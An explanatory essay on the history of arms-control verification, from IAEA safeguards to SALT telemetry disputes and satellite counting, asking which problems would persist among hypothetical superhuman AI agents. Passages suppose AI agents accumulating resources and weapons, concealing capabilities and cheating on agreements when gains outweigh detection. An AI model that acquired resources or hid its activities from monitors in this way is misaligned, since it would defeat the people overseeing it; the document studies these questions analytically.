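# Which verification problems of human arms control would persist among superhuman AI agents

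## What does verifying an arms agreement involve?

In arms control, rival powers agree to limit their weapons. CNAS (2022), a think tank in Washington, uses the term for agreements between states on the research, development, production, fielding or use of particular weapons. Governments often sign such agreements with rivals they do not trust, so they check whether those rivals comply. Monitoring means collecting information about what a party to the agreement is doing, and verification means judging from that information whether the party complies.

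States have worked seriously on verifying arms agreements since the early 1960s, with mixed results. Some of their problems seem to come from human limitations, such as low-resolution images, too few analysts, and honest misreadings. Others seem to come from what each side stands to gain. This distinction becomes important when the parties are superhuman AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals and exceed the best humans in perception and reasoning. Those abilities might solve the problems caused by missing or misread information, but they would help much less with a party that understands the situation fully and still gains by cheating.

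### Why rivals would limit arms at all

The usual starting point is the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it as the problem that many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy of that size could also raid any other country's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies, whether or not Britain intended to.

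Arming in response to a rival is often a waste, and the people doing it sometimes know this. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 on rival British and Russian railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memo, if both countries built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off". It still recommended building, because letting Russia build alone would be worse. Jervis points out that the memo never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, which is the outcome arms control is meant to achieve.

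In *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*, the engineer and presidential science adviser Jerome Wiesner wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union were each running an arms race with themselves. Because neither would lag behind for long, each had to work ever harder for the same security. In the same issue, Robert Bowie, a Harvard specialist in international affairs, answered the objection that such hostile enemies could not cooperate. He argued that a large nuclear war would serve neither side's political aims, so both had an interest in preventing an unintended one and in making deterrence cheaper. Bowie trusted the Soviets to pursue their own interests rather than to act in good faith, so he argued that a workable agreement had to make compliance more advantageous than evasion.

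That hard-headed premise is what lets the argument travel to AI agents. Shulman and Armstrong cite a point by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro: entities with a wide variety of goals will find those goals easier to achieve with more resources and with adequate defence against attack. Take an agent with a limited goal, say to keep one region's power grid running, and no wish for anything beyond it. It still has reason to store energy, hold spare computing power and keep some weapons against sabotage. A neighbouring agent with an equally modest goal sees a growing stock of things that would also serve for an attack, and builds up its own. Neither wants what the other has, and both pay. (If one of them did want everything, there would be no dilemma, just a threat.)

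How badly this would go depends partly on how vulnerable the agents are. Jervis thought that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and that a state able to survive a surprise attack can safely wait and see. An agent with working copies in many places might also be able to wait, while one that depended on a single data centre would have very little room to do so.

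### From declaration to response

Full verification has four steps: declaration, monitoring, judgement and response. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna, carries out all four, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise never to make them, and each must declare how much nuclear material it has and where. A declaration is useful even from a country that may be cheating, because inspectors can compare it with what they find. A mismatch is evidence even if they have not yet proved what the missing material was for.

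The next step is monitoring, in which inspectors measure the material, check the layout of plants, and leave cameras and seals behind. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications on the ground in 191 states, ran nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. Most of this is cooperative monitoring, which needs the help of the party being monitored. National technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts, don't need that help. Baker notes that some US–Soviet missile treaties relied on these and presumably on spies. New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, combined both approaches. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it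 provided for national technical means, exchanges of data and notifications, and on-site inspections.

Someone must then judge what the evidence means, which involves more than deciding whether a party broke the rule. Bowie's list of questions for a government to ask before signing is still a good guide: how likely it is that another party could evade the limits without prompt detection, how far the violation would upset the military balance, and whether and how fast the victim could make up the loss. Parties can tolerate slow detection if a violation would take years to matter, but not if one hidden weapon would be decisive.

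Inspectors have less control over the response than over any other step. The IAEA's governing board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, and by October 2026 the agency had done so with Iran, according to the headline of Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In November, Iran told the agency that discussions on monitoring could not go ahead while it was under threat of military attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

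Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and attributed this to political choice rather than neglect.

### Correct is not the same as complete

Inspectors check whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that what it declares is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. They can test correctness by going to a declared facility and counting what is there, but to test completeness they have to establish that no undeclared facility exists anywhere in the country.

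The IAEA had in practice concentrated on declared material at declared sites for about twenty years when, in 1991, it uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Governments then strengthened the system, in particular through "additional protocols" that give inspectors more information and access to more places. Checking that a declaration is complete is still harder than checking that it is correct. Of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in 2024, the IAEA concluded for 75 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared.

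Two older cases suggest why. According to the IAEA's bulletin, South Africa's authorities cooperated through a long and difficult process that eventually succeeded. North Korea cooperated well at first, then less and less as problems surfaced, and the agency could not determine whether the country's first report was complete. The inspectors' own data had exposed inconsistencies, but the government was unwilling to help resolve them.

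The overall record is better than these stories imply. Baker reviewed nuclear verification and found no known major failures in the strongest widely used systems for nonproliferation, US–Russian arms limits and test bans. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. The finding deserves some caution because the strong systems faced few, if any, known attempts at serious violation, and a perfectly hidden violation would go uncounted.

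Five difficulties keep coming back in this history:

- Satellites and other remote sensors miss what a party keeps under a roof, underground or inside a closed container.
- Much of the relevant equipment, material and knowledge is dual-use, with civilian as well as military purposes, so finding it proves little.
- Negotiators need counting rules, agreed conventions that assign a number to an item whatever it actually carries or can do, and the number may be a poor guide to the threat.
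- A party may cheat knowingly, because it expects to gain more than detection would cost it.
- A party may comply for years and then withdraw when limits no longer suit it.

The transparency–security trade-off makes several of these problems worse. Access that proves compliance can also reveal information that helps an attacker, and *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) treats this trade-off as a feature of any agreement with monitoring.

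### Why rational parties miss a better deal

Even very clever agents can fail to find an arrangement that suits everyone. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, shows how this can happen and why it is still reasonable to expect them to succeed. Both sides lose something by fighting, so whatever settlement a war ends in, both would have done better to agree on it beforehand. Fearon asks why rational leaders would ever fight, given this.

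In his example, two parties are dividing $100. Either can choose war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Both therefore do better than war under any split that gives each more than $30, which in whole dollars means any split from 31–69 to 69–31.

The general version is hardly more complicated. Set the whole stake at 1, let *p* be the chance that party A wins, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to A and B. A prefers any share above *p* − *a* to fighting. B, who gets the remainder, prefers peace as long as A's share stays below *p* + *b*. Between these two points lies a range of bargains of width *a* + *b*, and since war always costs something, the range is always there. (Fearon assumes that neither party likes gambling for its own sake, that the stake can be divided, and that there is one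 true value of *p*, even if nobody knows it.)

Parties that are too optimistic about winning may not see the bargains that would benefit them both. If A puts its own chance of winning at *p* and B puts its own at *r*, no bargain satisfies both once *p* + *r* − 1 exceeds *a* + *b*. In the $100 example, the costs add up to 0.4 of the stake. Two parties that each rate their chances at 65% can still settle, since each demands only $45. If each rates its chances at 75%, they can't settle, because each demands $55 and together the demands exceed $100.

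Fearon considers three possible sources of such a disagreement, which are emotional bias, the complexity of war, and private information, meaning something one party knows and the other does not. Under the strict definition of rationality, only private information can explain the disagreement, because fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. The parties must also have a reason to misrepresent what they know, since otherwise they could just tell each other. A weak party may get a better deal by seeming strong, and a strong one may want to hide its strength. Fearon cites the historian Ian Nish on the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, when many Russians thought little of Japan's military, possibly because the Japanese army had a policy of concealment, while Japan's ally Britain had a more accurate view.

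Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem. Both sides may know everything relevant and prefer the same deal, but one of them will later have reason to break it, for example once power has shifted in its favour. The other side foresees this and refuses the deal. Fearon also allows that a stake might be indivisible, like a throne that only one prince can occupy, but finds this less convincing. Parties can usually add side payments, link the dispute to other issues, or draw lots, as Mafia families have reportedly done with construction contracts.

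Fearon wrote about war, but a wasteful arms race poses the same puzzle, since both sides would prefer the same balance at lower cost. Verification directly addresses the problem of private information by replacing a rival's word with an inspector's count. It does less to solve the commitment problem because, as Jervis observed, even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that the other side will not develop aggressive intentions later. Inspection can still provide warning, which is sometimes enough.

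Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* extends Fearon's list to AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AI systems with abilities as broad as a human's). It assumes the agents are fully rational in the economist's sense, and it counts conflict as costly if some other outcome would have been better for everyone involved. Private information and the inability to commit remain on the list. Indivisibility remains only where the parties cannot randomise, and Clifton notes that a lottery also needs commitment, because after the draw the loser has no reason to give up the prize unless something binds it to do so.

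Miscoordination is another important cause of conflict. Suppose that in the $100 example each party irrevocably commits to accept no less than $60 before it learns what the other has done. Each demand is sensible on its own, because a 60–40 split is better than war for both parties. But the demands add up to $120, so the parties fight, even though neither hid its strength and both could make binding commitments. Their ability to commit caused the conflict, so more capable agents could face a worse form of this problem than states do.

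Clifton's appendix lists two more possibilities, which Clifton considers unlikely. Agents might settle into a bad equilibrium when a better one was available, or they might refuse to cooperate because they fear that someone will punish cooperators. The whole scheme also leaves out agents for whom conflict is not a loss, such as purely spiteful ones.

### Separating ignorance from incentives

Fearon's distinction between limited reasoning and private information suggests a way to sort the difficulties of arms control. A difficulty that would disappear if every party had excellent perception and reasoning is caused by ignorance, while one that would remain is caused by the parties' incentives. Most real difficulties will have both causes.

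Every agent in this scenario is superhuman compared with people, but it need not be superhuman compared with its rivals. An inspector may read satellite images better than any human analyst, but the agent it inspects knows better than any human general what those images will show. It is easy to assume by mistake that only the inspector has these new abilities, which makes nearly every verification problem look solvable.

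The security dilemma is a decent test case. Jervis argued that it operates more strongly on leaders who do not understand it. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, assured the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and suggested that any nation that felt targeted by it had a guilty conscience. He seems not to have considered that a rival might be honestly afraid. Excellent reasoners would presumably avoid that error, but they could recognize that a rival may be frightened and still not know whether it is. The British in the 1930s were alert to the dilemma, partly because of how they understood the First World War, and they wrongly treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. A rival whose peaceful aims are beyond doubt today may also have other aims in ten years. Better reasoning would therefore reduce the dilemma, perhaps by a lot, but not eliminate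 it.

Clifton gives two reasons why the test is an idealisation. First, even excellent reasoners have limits. A very complex agent's willingness to fight might depend on so many things that a rival could find it out only by running simulations that require a lot of computation. Second, AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can examine one another's inner workings or design more transparent successors. During that period, they might handle these problems little better than people do.

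Nobody has observed superhuman AI agents negotiating or breaking an arms agreement. Claims about them rest on theory, the human record and the behaviour of present AI systems, and none of these is a close match. Fearon's theory treats each state as a single rational actor and deliberately sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer the harm. An AI agent might fit that model better than any government does, but this is a guess. The human record is extensive, but in most episodes the effects of ignorance and incentives are hard to separate. Researchers can experiment on present AI systems, though none of these has its own arsenal to bargain over.

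*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) was an early comparison of AI and nuclear arms control. Some writers had argued that competition between countries would defeat any attempt to slow AI development, as efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had sometimes failed. Shulman examined the limits of that analogy. In a follow-up, Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to do. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computing hardware. A violator might also secretly grow strong enough to withstand any later sanctions.

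That work and Baker's both consider agreements between states to limit AI. AI agents that sign their own agreements are a different case, but they would face the same physical problem, since much of what they might want to limit would be computers and software. Baker is more hopeful about this problem than Shulman and Armstrong. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and Baker argues that, with enough preparation, checking those chips would be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have already managed. The disagreement depends in good part on how much of an AI project an outsider can see.

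## Would sharper sensing settle what each side has?

For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had to judge each other's arsenals from outside. The Soviet government refused on-site inspections for decades. *Verification Technologies* (1991), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, reports that until 1986 the United States monitored arms agreements almost entirely through intelligence it gathered on its own. Those years were in effect a long trial of national technical means, and many of the failures are documented well enough that we can ask which ones a better observer would have avoided.

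### What each kind of sensor picks up

Imagery is good for counting. In the 1960s the United States flew two kinds of photographic satellite. As The Space Review describes, CORONA covered large areas and found the targets, while GAMBIT took detailed pictures of a few of them, from which analysts worked out, for example, a missile's range or a bomber's load. By 1979 one satellite could do both jobs. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), an Ohio State University paper in favour of the treaty of that name, put the smallest detail visible from 100 miles away at six inches to a foot. Infrared sensors worked at night and through some camouflage, though their pictures were about ten times coarser. Imaging radar worked through cloud.

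A photograph of a silo shows little about how the missile inside performs, so American analysts also watched test flights. Radars around the edges of the Soviet Union and across the Pacific tracked each missile, which gave analysts its range, its approximate size and shape, and the number of warheads it released. Analysts also listened to telemetry, the engineering measurements that a missile radios to its builders during a test. Fuel-flow readings, for example, helped them calculate the missile's range, launch-weight (the weight of the loaded missile) and throw-weight (the weight of its warheads, the mechanism that releases them, and any devices for getting past defences).

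The Mershon Center paper argued that all this made serious cheating very risky. A new weapon goes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and the United States could watch every stage but the first. If it had only a 50% chance of noticing each of the other four, a secret programme would escape detection with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. But this calculation holds only if the four chances are independent, and they probably aren't. A government that has worked out how to hide a factory has presumably also planned how to hide its test range. If hiding one stage guaranteed hiding the others, the chance of escape would stay at 50%.

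### Not to interfere and not to conceal

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced SALT I in 1972 and SALT II in 1979. Before SALT I, researchers had worked intensively on ways to verify limits without entering the other side's territory, according to the US Department of State's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The need for this kind of verification led negotiators to limit launchers rather than warheads, because satellites could in theory detect launchers, while counting warheads would have required inspectors, according to *The Verification Issue* (Dewey 1987), a critique published by the conservative Heritage Foundation.

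Satellites were useful only if the other side left them alone and did not hide what they were meant to observe. In the 1972 agreement, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*, both governments therefore promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification. But the concealment ban did not require either side to change its current construction, assembly or overhaul practices, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could keep it.

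The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II, 1979) was more specific. It barred both sides from covering missile silos with shelters that impeded verification, and from hiding during tests which missile went with which launcher. The two governments also exchanged figures, with the Soviet Union declaring 1,398 launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and the United States 1,054. The Mershon Center paper conceded that the Soviet Union might secretly deploy 100 missiles of an existing type, equal to about 7% of its declared launcher total. That is not a trivial number of ICBMs, but it was probably too few to upset the balance.

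### The quarrel over encrypted tests

Telemetry complicated the promise not to conceal. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light ICBM, and a missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5% from those of earlier missiles. Checking a 5% difference in throw-weight requires good telemetry data, which the Soviet Union had begun to encrypt. As a compromise, the treaty allowed each side to transmit telemetry however it liked, including in code, except where this impeded verification of compliance.

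Washington and Moscow had argued about what this meant before they signed. In *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, Vance reported telling the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on 23 December 1978 that the Soviet practice in a test of 29 July would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Gromyko "did not contradict" him, but silence was a weak basis for agreement on a treaty clause. After another encrypted test that December, the Carter administration cautioned Moscow about doing the same under the new treaty, according to the press report *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*. The United States Government (1985) later concluded that the Soviet Union had violated the encryption provision, but no neutral body ruled on the matter.

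General Edward Rowny, who had represented the US Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, called the December 1978 deal a "Catch 22" in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. The label is understandable, because to show that encryption impeded verification, the United States had to show that the hidden readings mattered, but it could not read them. It could name the readings it was missing, but doing so would tell the Soviet Union which ones it had been using.

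Would a far better codebreaker have solved this? Probably not, if officials described the code correctly. In *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, another press report, a US official says that the Soviets were using a one-time code. In the ideal version of such a code, the sender adds a fresh random number to every reading. Suppose the readings run from 0 to 99 and the sum wraps round after 99. A fuel-flow reading of 40 with a random key of 25 goes out as 65. But a reading of 10 with a key of 55 would also go out as 65, as would every other reading with some equally likely key. The listener who receives 65 has therefore learned nothing about the fuel flow, and no amount of intelligence changes that. (Real codes fall short of this ideal when someone reuses a key or generates it badly, and a superhuman agent would be very good at noticing such slips. Its superhuman rival would also be less likely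 to make them.)

Even when telemetry is encrypted, the listener can learn some facts about a missile by other means. The same official mentioned a secret American method for determining a missile's accuracy without telemetry, but expected range, launch-weight and throw-weight to be hard to determine without the fuel-flow data.

### Three inspections or seven

Underground nuclear tests posed a different problem, because the evidence reached everyone but was hard to interpret. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the negotiations of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake by the vibrations in the ground. The negotiations failed, and the treaty the governments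 signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

Better seismology makes each inspection more likely to find a secret test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 events a year in the Soviet Union look suspicious, one of them is a secret test, and the seismic records don't distinguish it from the rest. Three inspections then have a 3% chance of finding the test, and seven have a 7% chance. If better analysis clears 90 of the harmless events, the chances rise to 30% and 70%. Once only three events remain in doubt, the three inspections the Soviets offered cover all of them, and the two sides have no reason to argue over the number.

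Seismologists have made much progress toward sharper sensing. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) reports that the organisation preparing to run that system now uses machine learning to tell earthquakes from nuclear tests. The organisation combines seismic records with sound waves in the ocean, very low-pitched sound in the air, and traces of radioactive material. An event that looks ambiguous in one record may be clear in another. For example, an earthquake does not release fresh fission products.

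Still, better analysis can only use the signal that arrives, and a tester can make that signal smaller. In cavity decoupling, the tester muffles the shock by setting off the bomb inside a large enough underground cavity. Daley notes that the effect was real, but that its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the digging, and whether the explosion would stay contained. Opponents of a test ban stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out. Better knowledge of the geology could narrow that disagreement considerably, but it could not have determined the numbers three and seven, which Daley describes as political judgements about how much doubt each government should accept.

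### Counting launchers from orbit

In *Inspections without Inspectors*, written as New START was nearing its end, Morić and Korda (2025) make the most developed recent case for relying on remote sensing. Because Russia opposed intrusive inspections, they propose keeping the treaty's limits and checking them by satellite, with help from the observed party that they call "cooperative technical means". The parties would actively put things on display, whereas SALT mostly required them not to hide things.

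Morić and Korda argue that analysts can use satellites to count all four kinds of strategic launcher: missile silos, mobile missile launchers, submarines and heavy bombers. Silos are the easiest to count. An American Minuteman silo is about 24 metres deep and 7.6 metres wide, and digging one produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. In 2021, several teams of analysts outside government found hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months. Factories for the other launchers are few and well known, so analysts can use satellites to monitor what comes out of them.

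What an analyst can learn depends on resolution. Morić and Korda reprint a table from a 1996 US government brief, excerpted here with figures in metres.

| Target | Notice it | Recognise the general type | Identify the exact type | Analyse it technically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships and submarines | 10–30 | 4.5–6 | 0.6–1.5 | 0.045–0.3 |
| Aircraft | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Missile sites | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.045 |
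| Nuclear weapon components | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.0015 |

The best ordinary commercial images now have a resolution of about 0.3 metres, which covers most of the table apart from its last column. They can show an open silo door, which requires only 1.2 to 2.5 metres, but perhaps not whether there is a missile inside. In one commercial picture of a submarine with its hatches open, five bumps in the tubes could be either missile canisters or protective water seals. American spy satellites do better. Outside analysts worked out that a classified picture President Trump posted on Twitter in August 2019 had a resolution of 0.1 metres or finer.

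The finest detail a telescope can separate is roughly 1.22 times the wavelength of the light, times the distance, divided by the width of the mirror. For green light and a satellite 250 kilometres up, a mirror 1.5 metres wide gives a resolution of about 0.1 metres. Resolving the 0.0015 metres in the bottom row would take a mirror about 100 metres wide, even without blurring from the air. A superhuman agent might find a way to build one, or link several smaller telescopes to do the same work, but it could not get that detail by analysing its existing pictures more closely.

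This is why the proposal needs displays. The inspecting party would choose a time and a silo or docked submarine, and the host would open the doors as a satellite passed over. The host could also light the inside of the silo, paint the missile's cover a distinctive colour or put radar reflectors in empty silos. Bombers and mobile launchers would carry large codes that cameras in orbit could read. A study from 2000 estimated that loading one large Russian missile took about 12 hours, so a satellite would have to return more often than that to prevent the host from loading a missile between passes.

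Warheads are harder to check than launchers. New START avoided the problem for bombers by counting each one as a single warhead. A ballistic missile carries its warheads inside re-entry vehicles, cone-shaped shells that protect them during their return through the atmosphere. Under the proposal, the host would uncover the front of a chosen missile, and satellites would count the re-entry vehicles. Six cones would mean at most six warheads, and possibly fewer, since any cone might be a decoy and a camera in orbit can't detect what is inside. An upper limit is most of what the inspecting party needs to check compliance with a treaty ceiling, but it would be much less help in checking that a warhead due for destruction was real.

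The count also covers only the missiles on display. Suppose a cheat has overloaded a tenth of a large missile force and the inspector picks missiles at random. Ten checks then have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of including at least one overloaded missile, and thirty checks have a 96% chance. These odds hold only if the host has no time to remove the extra warheads after it hears which missile the inspector has picked. Morić and Korda expect that remote checks could be more frequent than visits because they are less disruptive.

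Their historical evidence is encouraging but thin. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union observed SALT II until 1986 without ratifying it, and relied on satellites and other intelligence to check compliance. But during that period Washington accused Moscow of breaking the encryption rule. They also cite a US assessment from January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, in which officials expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. These officials felt able to judge from a distance, but no known large violation tested that ability, as was also the case with the strong systems that Baker reviewed.

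### What a better analyst would fix

Some Cold War failures look like failures of attention or speed. The Soviet Union built a missile-tracking radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the United States considered a breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. According to Dewey, American intelligence missed the radar for about 18 months because it did not know to look for it. Another critic's paper, *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, complains about the delay in assessing the SS-19, a Soviet missile that reportedly first flew in early 1973. American analysts could not estimate its size and throw-weight confidently enough to question the Soviets about it until early 1975. This delay came before large-scale encryption and before the United States lost its listening posts in Iran.

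Agents that could examine every picture and signal as it arrived, and compare it with everything they had seen before, should rarely make mistakes like these. Such mistakes were a large part of what made verification difficult for people. But the agents would also need plenty of sensors, because good judgement can't make up for photographs that were never taken. Dewey attributes blind spots of this kind partly to the United States concentrating its limited resources on a few strategically important parts of the Soviet Union.

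It is also sometimes unclear whether analysts overlooked evidence or had none to find. Dewey writes that in 1987 the United States was still uncertain whether the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, carried ten warheads or fourteen or more. The answer may have been in the test records. It is equally possible that the United States had collected nothing that could distinguish the two cases, and that a brilliant analyst would have reported the same uncertainty, though sooner and with better reasons.

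### What would stay hidden

Sometimes a fact produces no signal that a distant sensor can use. The Mershon Center paper, though optimistic, admitted that nobody could tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one by its exterior, and that a cruise missile's range was unverifiable because a military could trust the weapon without ever testing it near full range. Other facts produce a signal that fades over a short distance. To help tell the banned SS-20 missile, with three warheads, from the permitted SS-25, with one, American laboratories had to develop a neutron detector that inspectors could use on site. An agent watching from orbit could make an excellent guess about what was in a canister, but its rival would know what such guesses rest on and could arrange the surroundings to mislead it.

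The observed party also has considerable control over what can be seen. According to Dewey, US satellite counts of SS-20 missiles were based on canisters and the sliding-roof garages that housed them. A 56-foot missile fits in any tunnel or moderately large building. In Dewey's example, the United States estimates that there are 440 launchers and the Soviet Union accepts this figure, but the true number is 800. A treaty to halve the force should leave 220 launchers but instead leaves 400. Even if every launcher that the Soviet Union displayed or destroyed were genuine, the error would remain, because it comes from launchers that the Soviet Union never declared.

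Morić and Korda's proposal reduces this control but doesn't remove it. For example, they suggest laying metal chains across the access roads to weapon stores, so that a passing truck would shift them into a pattern that radar satellites could detect. But the host has to agree to the chains, which would cover only the stores it has declared. They accept that satellites would miss some small deceptions, especially ones involving only a few weapons, and argue that large ones would need ever more hidden infrastructure. They also think that a refusal to cooperate or explain is a better sign of cheating than anything inspectors usually find. That seems right about a party that has already agreed to cooperate, but a refusal reveals little about a party that never did.

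Technology that improves detection can also improve concealment. Allison and Herzog model this for secret nuclear weapons programmes by tracking the gap between the ability to hide and the ability to detect. In their version without extra incentives to cheat, a large early investment in detection cuts the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years from 0.17 to almost zero if hiding technology doubles in capability every three years. If it doubles every seven months, the same investment cuts the number only from 0.40 to 0.39. They chose many of the model's inputs because they seemed plausible, and they do not offer the results as a forecast.

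## Could a better mind tell weapons from civilian equipment?

An inspector can see a machine clearly and still not know whether to object to it. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's arms manufacturing, and Allied inspectors visited German factories to check compliance. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the trouble they had. Many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods. The inspectors had orders to separate general machinery from machinery designed specifically for weapons, such as gun lathes, but many machines suited both purposes. One firm, Rhein-Metall, produced artillery under cover of railway work. Because the Allies left much of Germany's stock of machine tools in place, inspectors had to keep making surprise visits in case a factory had secretly switched to making arms.

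A sharper inspector would probably have caught Rhein-Metall, but would probably still have needed the repeat visits, because a lathe that makes railway parts in March can make gun parts in April.

### Why some dual-use technologies are easier to limit

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use alone can't explain why governments have limited some technologies and failed to limit others. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference with two properties.

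Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on how much the military and civilian versions differ in appearance, development and deployment, and on how fast someone could convert the civilian version into the military one. When distinguishability is low, the parties need more information to check compliance, which usually means more intrusive inspections.

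Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit. High integration makes inspections riskier for the host, because an inspector who comes to check one item will learn about many others. An agreement is hardest to reach when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, because the parties then need close inspections when those inspections are riskiest.

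They tested this on 24 weapon technologies. Some of these changed character over time, which gave 29 episodes in all.

| Military and civilian versions | Range of uses | Episodes | Examples | What states managed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970, early satellites | Agreements with various kinds of monitoring |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Warships, aircraft, tanks | Mostly agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
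| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, the strongest with intrusive inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, later satellites, modern biotechnology | Almost none |

Vaynman and Volpe grade 23 episodes as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral. That is a good score, but I would discount it somewhat whoever had done the grading, and here the same two people coded both the causes and the outcomes. Motor vehicles count as strong support because no agreement limits them, though it isn't clear that any government ever wanted one. Chemical and biological technology also received identical codes, with military and civilian uses hard to distinguish and the technology rare in the armed forces but common in industry. Vaynman and Volpe put them in different rows only after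 examining whether military or commercial worries had dominated each negotiation.

The individual histories are more persuasive than the score. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities, but it noted in a 1962 estimate that the civilian and military programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, space launchers had grown larger and still used liquid fuel and well-known launch sites, while the missiles had moved into hardened silos. American analysts could now easily tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections in the SALT talks. Vaynman and Volpe argue that changes in the rockets explain this far more than better satellites do.

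Spacecraft became harder to classify as weapons or civilian equipment. In the 1960s American analysts could identify the purposes of Soviet satellites quite well, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had no verification provisions. Then both countries developed craft that could manoeuvre up to a satellite and dock with it to repair or sabotage it. When they discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, the Soviets repeatedly asked for it to cover the planned US Space Shuttle. The Americans answered that they would not use the Shuttle as a weapon, but could not find a good way for the Soviets to verify this. Talks failed then and twice more in the 1980s. Even complete blueprints would not have settled the argument, because a craft that can reach a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

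### Why nobody routinely inspects for biological weapons

A fermenter is a tank in which microbes or cells grow under controlled conditions. Vaccine makers need fermenters, and so would anyone growing bacteria for a weapon. A large weapons programme eventually needs stockpiles and delivery systems, which look different from anything in a vaccine plant. But most past programmes were small and were part of larger projects for defence against disease, where much of the work is the same as weapons work.

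The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but it has no standing inspection system. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the negotiators deliberately left verification out because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors on its territory and effective inspections would have had to be very intrusive. The United States also thought it could do without verification because it had decided to end its own programme, saw little military value in these weapons, and assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat. Soviet leaders had reached a different view of the weapons' value and invested heavily in them. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the United States might never have accepted the convention if it had judged Soviet intentions better.

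In 1995, governments began negotiating a protocol to close the gap. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the talks collapsed in the summer of 2001. The chairman, Tibor Toth, had drafted a 218-page compromise, but on 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the meeting that the United States could not support it and that no modification would make it work.

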